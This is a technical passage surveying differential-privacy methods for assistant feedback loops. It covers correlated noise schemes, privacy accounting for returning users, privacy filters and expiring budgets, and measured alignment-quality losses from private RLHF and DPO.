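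For longer runs, the operator should subtract a larger fraction λ of the last draw. Pillutla and colleagues suggest λ = 1 − 1/√n. The operator can instead set both B and C to the square root of A, a matrix whose first column begins 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16. The table compares the noise in the worst running sum with the noise in a single release, assuming each person takes part only once.

| Rounds | Independent noise | Tree | Fraction λ of the last draw subtracted | Square root of A |
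|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,752 | 42 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 17,520 | 132 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 4.2 |

With 1,752 rounds, the square root gives the same error as independent noise while using about 1/150 of the ρ. These figures assume one training step per round. With 100 steps per round, the 3.4 would rise only to 4.9.

Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) tried many values of λ in *DP-λCGD* and found that the value with the smallest error in the sums did not always produce the most accurate model. The best value also depended on the learning task.

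### Noise that fits in memory

To subtract old noise, the operator normally has to store it, and each noise vector has as many entries as the model has trainable weights. The square root of A uses the noise from every earlier step, so storage would grow throughout training.

Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) noise replaces this history with a few fading sums. In a Toeplitz matrix, an entry depends only on its distance from the diagonal. A BLT matrix has ones on the diagonal, and its entries i places below are

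$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\,q_j^{\,i-1},$$

with scales aⱼ and decay rates qⱼ. The operator keeps d buffers, which all start at zero. In each round it draws fresh noise, subtracts aⱼ times buffer j for every j, and adds what remains to the gradient. It then multiplies each buffer by its decay rate qⱼ and adds the noise it has just used. Buffers that fade quickly cancel recent noise, and those that fade slowly cancel noise from long ago. The three-round example is a BLT with one buffer and a = q = ½.

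McMahan and Pillutla (2025) point out in *An Inversion Theorem for Buffered Linear Toeplitz (BLT) Matrices* that the memory and time BLT matrices need per round don't grow with the number of rounds. If each person takes part once, using enough buffers brings the worst error as close as desired to that of the best Toeplitz matrix. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) found in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* that four buffers were enough in the settings they examined, and that more did not help.

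The memory saving is small for a phone keyboard but very large for an assistant. One noise vector for a model with seven billion trainable weights takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

| Noise | Vectors stored | Memory for seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| BLT | 4 | 112 GB |
| Tree | about 11 | 308 GB |
| Banded factorisation with 400 bands | 400 | 11,200 GB |

In a banded factorisation, C has non-zero entries only on the main diagonal and a fixed number of diagonals directly below it. Banded noise can have slightly less error than BLT noise if the operator plans the run correctly.

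DP-λCGD avoids storing noise by recreating the last draw from the saved state of the random-number generator. It then subtracts a fraction λ of that draw, as in the example. For the larger models in Kalinin and colleagues' tests, this took less than 2% more time than independent noise. Keeping old noise in the computer's main memory and copying it to the graphics processor added as much as 78%. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) extends the method to patterns that use several earlier draws. The generators in common use are not cryptographically secure, and Kalinin and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken the privacy protection.

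### When the same people come back

A user-level guarantee has to cover every round in which a person takes part. Someone who returns the next week with new feedback counts as taking part again, even if the operator clips each user's total for a round.

McMahan and colleagues describe the permitted patterns with two numbers: k, the maximum number of rounds in which a person can take part, and b, the minimum separation between two of those rounds. If C has no negative entries, its sensitivity is the length of the sum of the columns for the person's rounds, in the worst permitted pattern. For a Toeplitz matrix whose entries never increase away from the diagonal, the worst pattern starts in round 1 and repeats every b rounds:

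$$\text{sens}(C)=\Big\lVert\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}C_{:,\,1+jb}\Big\rVert,$$

where $C_{:,\,i}$ is column i.

In the three-round example, the columns for someone who takes part in rounds 1 and 3 are (1, ½, ¼) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, ½, 1¼). The squared length of this sum is 2.81, compared with 1.31 for round 1 alone, so ρ is 2.1 times as large. For someone who takes part in rounds 1 and 2, ρ is 2.9 times as large. With independent noise, taking part twice doubles ρ regardless of the gap between the rounds.

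The gap has a much larger effect in a long run. The following values are for a loop that runs every five hours for a year, with λ ≈ 0.976 and one training step per round.

| When the person takes part | ρ compared with taking part once: correlated noise | ρ compared with taking part once: independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 consecutive rounds | 4.0 | 2 |
| 2 rounds a week apart | 2.9 | 2 |
| 2 rounds 30 days apart | 2.1 | 2 |
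| 12 consecutive rounds | 131 | 12 |
| 12 rounds 30 days apart | 12.7 | 12 |

With correlated noise, participating in k rounds close together can multiply ρ by nearly k², while k well-separated rounds multiply it by little more than k. The operator has to set the noise for the worst pattern that the limits allow, even if nobody follows it. A limit on the number of rounds therefore works best with a minimum separation between them.

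In federated learning, each device can enforce the separation with a timer, for example by waiting three days before it takes part again. An assistant's operator could do the same for each account. But the formula uses the separation in rounds, which McMahan and colleagues note the operator learns only after training. If the operator instead sets the separation as a fixed number of rounds in advance, training may stop for lack of eligible users.

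Privacy accounting is easy to get wrong here. The conference version of Kairouz and colleagues' paper understated the sensitivity of a tree that spanned several passes through the data, because it did not account for the same person contributing to several rounds and more than once to the same larger node. The corrected version raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes sampled training in long runs.

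Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, studied the simpler task of publishing a running average, such as the average rating of an assistant's answers. When each person makes k well-separated contributions, their noise pattern gives an error of roughly √(k/t) after t steps. They prove that, for the kinds of matrices used in practice, the error at the end of the stream can be lower than this by at most a constant factor.

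They also tested their method on six months of card transactions from about 1,000 people. A separation of 1,000 transactions would have been ideal, but the estimate would have stalled because some people made too few purchases. They used 500 instead and got roughly accurate averages, though at ε = 10. No theory yet covers endless streams in which people keep returning.

### How much accuracy the noise pattern buys

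McMahan and colleagues compared noise patterns on the Stack Overflow task. Training ran for 2,052 rounds, and each user took part in at most six of them, at least 342 rounds apart. The table shows how often each model predicted the next word correctly.

| Noise | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Banded factorisation | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT with three buffers, planned for six rounds per user | 23.13% | 24.87% |
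| BLT with five buffers, planned for one round per user | 22.40% | 24.63% |
| Tree | 22.54% | 24.47% |

The comparison favours the tree, because the team used its most accurate version, which has no memory-efficient implementation, and an estimate that may understate its privacy loss. Even so, well-planned BLT noise was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the tree at ε = 2. Planning for the wrong number of rounds per user reduced accuracy by slightly more than that, which made BLT noise less accurate than the tree.

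The banded factorisation performed slightly better at ε = 2, in a test where the operator knew the exact length of the run and the exact separation. Its error rises quickly if people return sooner than planned, and it isn't clear how to continue it past the planned last round. BLT noise is the safer choice for a feedback loop because its performance drops less when the plan is wrong.

Theory suggests a larger advantage over independent noise than over the tree. When each person takes part in k evenly spaced rounds out of n, Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues give an error that grows like √(nk) for independent noise, k + √k n^{1/4} for DP-λCGD and k + √k log n for the best possible factorisation. If people take part very often, the term k dominates the error of both correlated methods, so a more elaborate pattern helps less.

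Operators who can draw random batches from stored feedback can combine sampling with correlated noise. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) does so while keeping a minimum separation between a record's appearances. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) covers records assigned to batches at random. Its accounting does not use simulation, which takes 100,000 times as much work for δ = 10⁻⁸ as for δ = 10⁻³.

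### Continuing from the last checkpoint

A company that continues training from its last saved model, or checkpoint, extends the same running sum, so new noise can still cancel old noise. This requires saving the buffers or the state of the random-number generator along with the weights. The company must keep the buffers or generator state as secret as the feedback itself, because anyone who knew the noise could subtract it from the published models.

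If the company continues from the old weights but starts a new noise pattern, the old noise stays in the model permanently. Suppose it trains for 100 steps a week for a year, and each person takes part in one step. With the square root of A, a single pattern for all 5,200 steps keeps the noise at 3.8 times that of a single release, while starting a new pattern every week raises it to 18 times by the end of the year. The difference is smaller if the same people return every week, because their contributions overlap within a single pattern. Kairouz and colleagues describe a compromise for repeated passes through the data. They ran 100 passes and started a new tree after every 20.

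Retraining from the original model each week loses the cancellation between versions, because the new model isn't the old sum plus a few more gradients. The old feedback is also used again, which raises k for the people who wrote it. But a company has no choice if it moves to a base model with a different number of weights, because the old buffers no longer fit.

Changing the learning rate is less disruptive because the company doesn't have to recalculate ε. The privacy loss still depends only on C and the size of the noise. The new rate does change how the gradients add up, and therefore A and the error, so the noise may cancel less well.

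### Evidence from small models

Kairouz and colleagues trained small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. McMahan and colleagues also used next-word models, including keyboard models with about 6.4 million weights. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues timed DP-λCGD on models with up to 632 million weights, but they tested how λ affects accuracy on a small image classifier and BERT-tiny, a very small language model. None of these experiments trained on preference records. Mistral-7B, the model in the membership tests on preference data, has about 1,100 times as many weights as the keyboard models.

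Training more weights takes more memory and also adds more total noise. Each trainable weight receives its own noise, so the total squared error in the running sum grows in proportion to the number of trainable weights. A company can reduce both the memory and the total noise by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model fixed.

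## Can a feedback loop run forever on a finite budget?

A feedback loop that adds a fixed privacy loss for the same people in every round will use up any finite budget. Suppose an operator promises that nobody's total ρ will exceed 0.52 (ε ≈ 7.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), and each round adds 0.01. Someone whose feedback enters every round reaches the limit after 52 rounds, which takes a year with weekly updates or about 11 days with updates every five hours.

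The operator could use less of the privacy budget in each successive round. If round t uses 0.316/t², the total stays below 0.52 however long the loop runs, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. But the noise multiplier then grows in proportion to t. With weekly updates it rises from 1.3 in the first week to 65 after a year and 654 after ten, so the model learns less and less from new feedback. To keep learning at the same rate, the operator needs either data that has not yet counted against the budget or a weaker privacy guarantee for old data.

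### Charging a model only to the data it used

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that relies on a steady supply of new data. Sage extends Google's open-source platform for training and deploying models. It splits the incoming data into blocks, for example one per day. A model can train on any combination of blocks, and Sage adds the model's full ε and δ only to the totals of the blocks it used. Sage permanently retires a block when its total reaches a preset ceiling, while new blocks start at zero.

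Take four daily blocks with a ceiling of ε = 1, and three models trained on different days.

| Block | Model A (Tuesday) | Model B (Wednesday) | Model C (Thursday) | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Wednesday | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Thursday | – | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each record belongs to one block, so the guarantee for the whole stream is the largest total in the last column, ε = 1. If the company had counted every model's ε against the entire stream, model B would have used up the budget, and the company could not have trained model C even though no model had used Thursday's data. By Friday, Sage has retired the Monday and Tuesday blocks. The next model can use Wednesday to Friday with an ε of up to 0.25, or only Thursday and Friday with an ε of up to 0.75, so the company has to choose between more data and less noise.

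This rule, called block composition, extends parallel composition to models trained on overlapping data. Lécuyer and colleagues prove that it still holds when later blocks contain people's reactions to earlier models, as long as a record influences those reactions only through private releases.

Companies could already avoid running out of privacy budget by training on each block separately and averaging the results, or by using each record for only one model. But averaging adds noise for every block, and using records only once leaves little data for each model. An experiment compared the methods on 37 million New York taxi rides and 45 million online ad impressions, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each stream. Block composition supported up to 0.7 new models an hour and released them within a day on average. With the older methods, release times rose above three days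 once more than 0.5 models arrived an hour. When the taxi data was split into blocks of 100,000 rides with noise added to each, a simple model needed almost 100 times as much data to pass its quality test.

Sage also saves budget by starting each model with a small ε and little data. If the model misses its quality target, Sage doubles either ε or the amount of data and trains again. The failed attempts count towards the total, but together they use no more budget than the successful one. At 0.7 models an hour, this method released taxi models four times as fast as using all the available budget at once, and ad models twice as fast.

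The quality tests also use private data, so Sage adds noise to them and counts them against the privacy budget. With the platform's usual tests, 38% of the accepted taxi models and 25% of the accepted ad models missed their targets. Correcting for the noise and for chance variation in the test data cut these shares to about 0.5% and 0.2%. A company that uses private user ratings to decide whether to release an assistant would need to make similar corrections. Sage's models were much smaller than an assistant's, with at most two hidden layers.

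### When the same people come back

With daily blocks, Sage's guarantee covers one record. It can cover all of one person's records from a day if training also caps each person's total contribution to a block. Lécuyer and colleagues call the focus on single records a key limitation.

A returning user's privacy loss depends on how the models combine the blocks. Suppose someone leaves one record a day for 30 days, and each model adds a privacy loss of ρ = 0.01 per record. The person's total ρ is 0.3 (ε ≈ 5.6) if every block trains a separate model, but it can reach 9 (ε ≈ 38) if one model trains on all 30 blocks. Combining blocks makes Sage efficient, but it also exposes regular users most. Capping each person's total contribution to a model would help, though the privacy losses from successive models would still add up.

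Sage's rules also work with one block per user, containing everything that person ever contributes. This gives the stronger guarantee, but a returning user's budget eventually runs out permanently, and only new users add more. Lécuyer and colleagues doubt that a mature company would attract enough new users, though a startup or a hospital might. Publishing user IDs as the list of blocks can reveal who has an account, so Lécuyer and colleagues suggest numbering users in the order they join and estimating the highest number privately.

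How long the whole service can keep training depends on how many people take part in each round. If everyone may take part in 52 rounds, 100 million contributors can supply 5.2 billion participations. With an update every five hours, these would last almost 300 years at 10,000 people per round, or seven months at five million. Private training benefits from large batches, so the shorter figure is plausible. Both figures assume that the company spreads participation evenly, which would mean ignoring most of the feedback from its most active users. Otherwise those users reach their limits first, and the assistant then learns only from people who use it less.

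### Choosing the costs along the way

Sage decides how much of the privacy budget to use on a model after seeing the results of earlier attempts. Ordinary composition theorems don't cover this, because they require the number of rounds and the privacy parameters of each round to be fixed in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) introduced two tools that do in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. A privacy filter checks the proposed parameters before each round and stops the process before the total exceeds a preset budget. A privacy odometer has no preset budget. After every round, it gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, and all these bounds must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

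Adding up the ε and δ values works for both tools. But the advanced composition formula doesn't necessarily give a valid bound when the values are chosen along the way. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that comes within a constant factor of that formula. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, then proved that for ρ, an operator can simply add up the values and stop before the sum exceeds the budget. An operator with a budget of 0.52 can use 0.01 in most weeks and 0.05 on a major release, and can choose each value after seeing the previous model.

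The proof follows a single quantity through the rounds. Let Z be the total privacy loss after t rounds, and for any α > 1 define

$$M_t=e^{(\alpha-1)Z-(\alpha-1)\alpha(\rho_1+\dots+\rho_t)}.$$

The next round multiplies the average of $e^{(\alpha-1)Z}$ by at most the factor that its ρ allows, whatever the earlier rounds produced. The second term in M's exponent divides by this same factor, so the average of M never rises above its starting value of 1. This remains true even if the operator uses past results to decide when to stop. Since the ρ values add up to at most the budget B, the average of $e^{(\alpha-1)Z}$ is at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha B}$, which is the definition of B-zCDP.

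An odometer's task is harder than a filter's because its bound must hold after every round, including one that someone picks because the loss is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues prove this with an adversary who watches the loss and stops the process at such a moment. The longer the process runs, the more chances the loss has to drift far above its average, so a bound that rarely fails after any particular round may be much more likely to fail at least once. A filter has to enforce only one fixed limit. In practice the difference is small. For a billion records and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the odometer's allowance for bad luck has to be about 6% larger than the filter's, leaving aside constant factors.

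Feldman and Zrnic build a simple tracker from a chain of filters, each with a small budget. When the next round would exceed the current filter's remaining budget, a new filter starts and the tracker's reading rises by one filter's budget. If each filter has a budget of 0.05 and each round uses 0.02, a filter covers two rounds and leaves 0.01 unused. After ten rounds the tracker shows 0.25, although the rounds used only 0.20. Smaller filters give finer readings but may leave more of the budget unused.

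Adding up privacy losses this way is not safe for every kind of accounting. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) studies f-DP, which describes a mechanism by the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections. It shows that the natural filter can fail after only two rounds. If the first output determines which mechanism runs next, the combination can leak more than the filter's budget allows, even though the filter approved each possible choice. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) characterises when natural filters work without extra privacy loss. An operator who adds up ρ avoids this problem, though the resulting ε may be somewhat higher than the one a numerical accountant would compute for a fixed plan.

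### What a filter can see

The ρ filter accounts for which mechanisms run, but not what they release. In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues showed that access to more information can increase the number of permitted releases by an arbitrarily large factor.

In one example, each output also announces which mechanism will run next, and once in a thousand rounds, on average, that mechanism would reveal the whole database. A filter that uses these announcements stops before the database is revealed and allows at least 631 releases on average. A filter whose stopping rule can't depend on them allows at most 1.001, with δ = 10⁻⁹. In another example, most releases cause no privacy loss, and one in about 700 causes a loss of size ε. A filter that uses the outputs can stop after the first such loss and allows at least 415 releases on average, while one that uses only the mechanisms allows at most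 1.54. These averages exclude the small share of runs, with probability δ, in which DP permits unlimited privacy loss.

Taylor and colleagues designed these examples to produce large gaps, and they don't claim that every data release has one. In a feedback loop that always uses the same clipping and noise, the operator knows every mechanism in advance, so watching them adds nothing. Watching the outputs could still help, but obvious rules based on the actual privacy loss can break the guarantee, because the stopping point then depends on what the outputs reveal. The filter in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) therefore decides before it sees each output whether to accept another request afterwards, assuming the worst possible request and database.

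Odometers also benefit from using the outputs. In one example, an odometer based only on the mechanisms overstates the privacy loss by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while one that also uses the outputs overstates it by at most 2 on average.

Randomness can also improve a filter, because DP sometimes permits a risky release only with a small probability. A randomised filter can allow such a release occasionally, while a filter without randomness must always refuse it. The best filter for each level of information is still unknown, so the ρ filter remains a sensible choice for a loop that has to work now.

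### Charging people for their actual influence

So far, everyone who takes part in a round has paid the full price, as if their gradient had reached the clipping cap. Many gradients are much shorter. Feldman and Zrnic charge each person according to the length of their clipped gradient $\bar g_i$. With the clipping cap C, the noise multiplier z and fresh noise in every round, person i pays

$$\rho_i=\frac{1}{2z^2}\left(\frac{\lVert \bar g_i\rVert}{C}\right)^2.$$

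Privacy loss is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient half as long uses a quarter as much of the budget. With a total limit of 0.52 and a loss of 0.01 per full-length gradient, the budget covers 52 full-length gradients or 208 half-length ones.

| Gradient length compared with the cap | ρ per round | Weekly rounds before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | 0.01 | 52 (1 year) |
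| Half | 0.0025 | 208 (4 years) |
| One tenth | 0.0001 | 5,200 (100 years) |

Before each round, the operator calculates each person's privacy loss and leaves out anyone who would exceed the limit. It can also shorten a person's last gradient to fit the remaining budget instead of leaving them out. Everyone gets the same guarantee as before, but people with short gradients can keep contributing long after ordinary accounting would have stopped them. If the data stays on users' devices, each device can run its own filter and stop responding when its budget runs out.

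This method needs a filter because the gradients depend on the current model, which depends on earlier noisy results, so nobody can know each person's privacy loss in advance. The decision to leave someone out must also depend only on that person's data and the released models. If it depended on other people's data, removing one person could change who else takes part, which could reveal the removal. Feldman and Zrnic therefore calculate each person's privacy loss for the worst possible set of other participants.

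People whose feedback the model predicts poorly will tend to have large gradients and drop out first. Membership attacks can probably also identify these people most easily, so the filter limits their exposure where the risk is high. But the assistant stops learning from some of the feedback that could improve it most.

The operator can't publish the individual totals, because a high total suggests that someone's feedback was unusual, and a sudden rise could show when it became so. Feldman and Zrnic note that the operator can show each total to the person it concerns, because other people's data affects it only through models that are already public. Publishing the average total, or the number of people who have dropped out, would require more noise and use more of the privacy budget. The operator therefore has to promise the common limit publicly, even if most people stay far below it.

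A service might also let users choose their own privacy limits, but this can create new risks. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (January 2026) examines systems that protect cautious users by sampling their data less often, and shows that each person's sampling rate depends on everyone's choices. A company that assigns the limits, or a group of users acting together, can therefore make someone else more vulnerable without breaking the formal guarantee. The paper's attacks succeeded against 62% of their targets.

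### Protection that weakens with age

*Private Sums on Decayed Streams* (Bolot, Fawaz and colleagues, 2011) studies running totals that give more weight to recent data. One example is a sliding window, such as the number of thumbs-up in the past seven days. After a week, a rating no longer affects new totals, so its privacy loss stops growing, much as a block's does once Sage retires it. The counter can therefore run indefinitely with an ordinary ε guarantee for each rating and an error of about 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

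Bolot and colleagues also defined privacy with expiration, which weakens the guarantee as records age. A record of age d may have a privacy loss of up to ε g(d), where g never decreases. Their algorithms cover the most abrupt case, in which a record loses all protection after a set time. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* covers slower declines in protection.

The simplest such counter adds fresh noise of a fixed size to every total. Suppose the operator publishes a total every five hours, and each release adds ε = 0.01 to a rating's privacy loss. With Laplace noise, the standard deviation stays at about 141 thumbs-up however long the counter runs, but the rating's privacy loss reaches about 0.34 after a week and 17.5 after a year. A better counter from the same paper also keeps its typical error bounded forever, but its privacy loss grows only slightly faster than (log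 d)^{3/2}. At that rate, the loss rises by roughly half between a rating's first and tenth year, instead of tenfold. A counter that protects every rating equally forever can't keep its error bounded this way.

Expiration suits data that becomes less sensitive with time. It also lets an operator publish a schedule showing how much protection people's data will have after a year or a decade. But the allowed privacy loss in these counters still has no upper limit.

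Some deployed systems reset the privacy budget after a fixed period, however much of it they have used. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* argues that this can multiply the worst-case loss by the number of resets, for instance if the system reuses old data. With a yearly ρ of 0.52, a record used every year for ten years reaches a total ρ of 5.2, or ε ≈ 27. If the company uses each record in only one year, the record stays at ε ≈ 7.4. A person who leaves new feedback every year can still reach 27 in ten years, and the figure keeps rising for as long as they use the assistant.

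Renewing the budget each year lets the company keep learning from its regular users without adding more noise each year, but it can then honestly promise a limit only for each year, not for a lifetime. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting for systems that look up documents before answering, argues that an ε is meaningful only when stated with the protected unit, the scope of the accounting and what counts as released. For a renewed budget, a complete statement might be "ε = 7.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for all feedback from one user in one calendar year, across every model version released".

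## How much alignment quality does privacy cost?

Clipping and noise make an assistant learn less from each piece of feedback. In published experiments, the resulting loss in alignment quality ranges from almost nothing to most of the usual gain from preference training. The size of the loss depends heavily on where the noise is added and on what the ε guarantee covers. Almost all of these experiments train a model once on a fixed dataset, so they measure the loss from a single update round rather than from years of repeated updates.

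### Noise in every training stage

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made the first attempt to put a whole RLHF pipeline under differential privacy. They clip gradients and add noise in all three stages:

1. Train the original model on example answers, such as people's summaries of Reddit posts.
2. Add an output layer to the resulting model and train it as the reward model.
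3. Train the model from stage 1 against the reward model with PPO. The private data in this stage consists only of prompts.

The ε covers one record, and the team assumed that each person contributes to only one stage. Under that assumption, parallel composition keeps the ε for the whole pipeline no higher than for a single stage. In a feedback loop, one conversation could easily supply both a preference and a prompt, and the user would then incur the privacy loss from both stages.

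The reward model needs its own noise even though stage 3 also adds some. Every gradient in stage 3 depends on the reward model, and through it on all the recorded choices, so drawing a random batch of prompts doesn't hide any of those choices. If the reward model is private, stage 3 can treat its scores as public. The team also made only one PPO update per batch, instead of the default four in a common software library, because repeated updates would have complicated the accounting.

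The next table shows the average reward for summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained without privacy did the scoring.

| ε | GPT-2 Medium, stage 1 only | GPT-2 Medium, all stages | GPT-2 Large, stage 1 only | GPT-2 Large, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| No privacy | 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 1.49 |

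At ε = 2, learning from preferences added 0.26 to the medium model's reward, about a quarter of what it added without privacy. The large model kept two thirds of its non-private gain. At ε = 1, both models ended up worse than they were after stage 1.

Privacy appears to lower quality much less in a second test, where GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 3.20 at ε = 4, while the best model without privacy scored 3.45. But this test is a weaker guide to learning from user feedback than the summaries, because a public sentiment classifier supplied the rewards, leaving no private preferences to learn.

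Chen and colleagues kept noisy gradients in every stage but changed how training uses them. Their optimiser, DP-AdamW, keeps running averages of the noisy gradients and of their squares, subtracts the noise's expected contribution from the average of the squares, and uses the result to scale each weight's step. These operations are post-processing, so they use no additional privacy budget. With DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at ε = 3, DP-AdamW achieved an average reward of 1.88, compared with 1.69 for plain noisy gradient descent.

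The choice of optimiser probably does matter, but these results are weak evidence of how much privacy reduces alignment quality. The Llama model scored slightly higher at ε = 3 than without privacy, and lower at ε = 1 (1.49) than at ε = 0 (1.60), where training can learn nothing from the data. Heavy noise can damage a model, which might explain the low score at ε = 1. The averages come from only 300 prompts and have no margins of error. The privacy accounting is also unclear. Chen and colleagues explain that their way of drawing batches rules out the usual analysis for random sampling, yet they list among their methods an accountant that relies on that analysis.

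### Noise in the reward model only

Cho and Sun add noise at a single point, where the gradients are easiest to control. The ε again covers a whole record.

1. Keep the original model's weights fixed and use it to turn each prompt x and answer a into a list of d numbers, φ(x, a), whose length is at most L.
2. Learn a list of weights θ with noisy gradients, so that the score of an answer is the sum of its numbers multiplied by these weights.
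3. For a new prompt, generate N answers with the original model and return the one with the highest score.

A record's gradient in step 2 is φ(x, a⁺) − φ(x, a⁻) times a factor between 0 and 1, so its norm is at most 2L and a clipping cap of 2L never changes it. In DPO, the gradient contains the relative change in an answer's probability, which can be very large for an improbable answer. Clipping therefore distorts many DPO updates even before noise is added.

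Cho and Sun prove that the shortfall from the ideal assistant is at most about

$$\frac{\eta d}{n}+\frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for n records, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data and the second is the price of privacy, which is smaller by a factor of nε². With 32,000 records and ε = 0.5, that factor is 8,000. The constants could change this a lot, and the proof assumes that a simple weighted sum can express people's true preferences. Still, it suggests that privacy needn't cost much when the trainable part is small and the gradients have a natural limit.

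The experiment used Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and 32,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers. On 8,000 other pairs, the private reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO reached about 52%, and a private pipeline with noise in both the reward model and the assistant reached about 53%.

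This comparison somewhat favors the reward model. The other two methods were scored on whether the assistant gave the preferred answer a higher total probability, and total probability depends on things like the answer's length. The experiment also has no result without privacy, so we can't tell how much accuracy the noise removed. Cho and Sun think the fixed representation limits accuracy more than the noise does, which would explain why a fourfold increase in ε helped so little.

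Their simulations allow a fairer comparison because the true rewards are known. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for departing from the original model, their method closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the ideal assistant. Private DPO widened that gap to 4.8 times its original size, so the company would have done better not to train. With only 100 records and a weak penalty, private DPO did better than their method, because a weak penalty magnifies errors in the reward model.

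The original model in this design never improves, and the reward model can only choose among the answers the original model writes. Cho and Sun show this limit with a request for a company founder's phone number. The system returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates, but with eight or more, the candidates included a refusal, and the reward model picked it. Generating eight candidates for each answer takes eight times as much computing as generating one.

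### Noise on the verdict only

When ε protects only the preference label, the prompt and both answers enter training untouched. The simplest method is randomised response. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, fit a reward model to such verdicts in two steps:

1. Each device reports the true verdict with probability α = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise the opposite.
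2. The company finds the reward model that makes the reported verdicts most probable, taking into account that a share 1 − α of them is false.

The correction in step 2 removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. In the team's analysis, n reported verdicts carry only as much information as (2α − 1)²n true ones. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 38,821 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness.

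| Training | Equivalent number of true verdicts | Win rate on test preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | – | 53.8% |
| Private verdicts, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private verdicts, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private verdicts, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 2, the private model gained about 40% as much as DPO did without privacy. Part of the difference may come from the training method rather than the noise, since the team didn't report results for their own method without noise.

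Jiang and colleagues developed PrivDPO, which builds the random reversal into DPO. Let ψ be the current model's probability that the rejected answer is better. A record's gradient is −(ψ/η)v, where the direction v depends only on the text and the model. Reversing the verdict changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v unchanged, so the noise only has to hide this one number.

1. Compute ψ, which DPO needs anyway.
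2. Replace it with a random value:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[8pt] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. Multiply the record's DPO loss by ψ̃/ψ and train as usual.

With ε = 1 and ψ = 0.3, the result is 0.88 with a probability of 73% and −1.28 with a probability of 27%, which averages 0.3. If the user had made the opposite choice, the two probabilities would be swapped. An observer who sees one of these values learns only as much as ε allows. More than a quarter of the updates push the model the wrong way, so training has to average over many records.

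PrivDPO doesn't need a separate gradient for each record. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one such gradient takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training software for large models never assembles it in one place. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. PrivDPO consistently beat other private methods, without a notable loss of quality even at the largest size. This result is encouraging, but it applies to hiding a single bit per record. The ε also covers one pass through the data, so three passes with fresh random draws at ε = 1 give a total ε of 3.

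### Synthetic preferences in place of real ones

A company can also use the private feedback to generate artificial preference records, then train only on those. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* presents one such method, DPPrefSyn. Its ε covers a whole record.

1. Convert each prompt with its preferred answer, and with its rejected answer, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
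2. Privately reduce the differences to 20 numbers each, and privately sort them into five clusters of similar preferences.
3. Train a simple reward model for each cluster with noisy gradients.
4. Take public prompts and have a language model write five answers to each. Draw a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and let its reward model pick the best and worst answers as the new preference pair.

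In the main experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained on example answers and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose Pythia's answers over the preferred answers in the test data.

| Dataset | Before training | Real feedback, ε = 2 | Real feedback, no privacy | Synthetic feedback, ε = 2 | Synthetic feedback, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant conversations | 2.1% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
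| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
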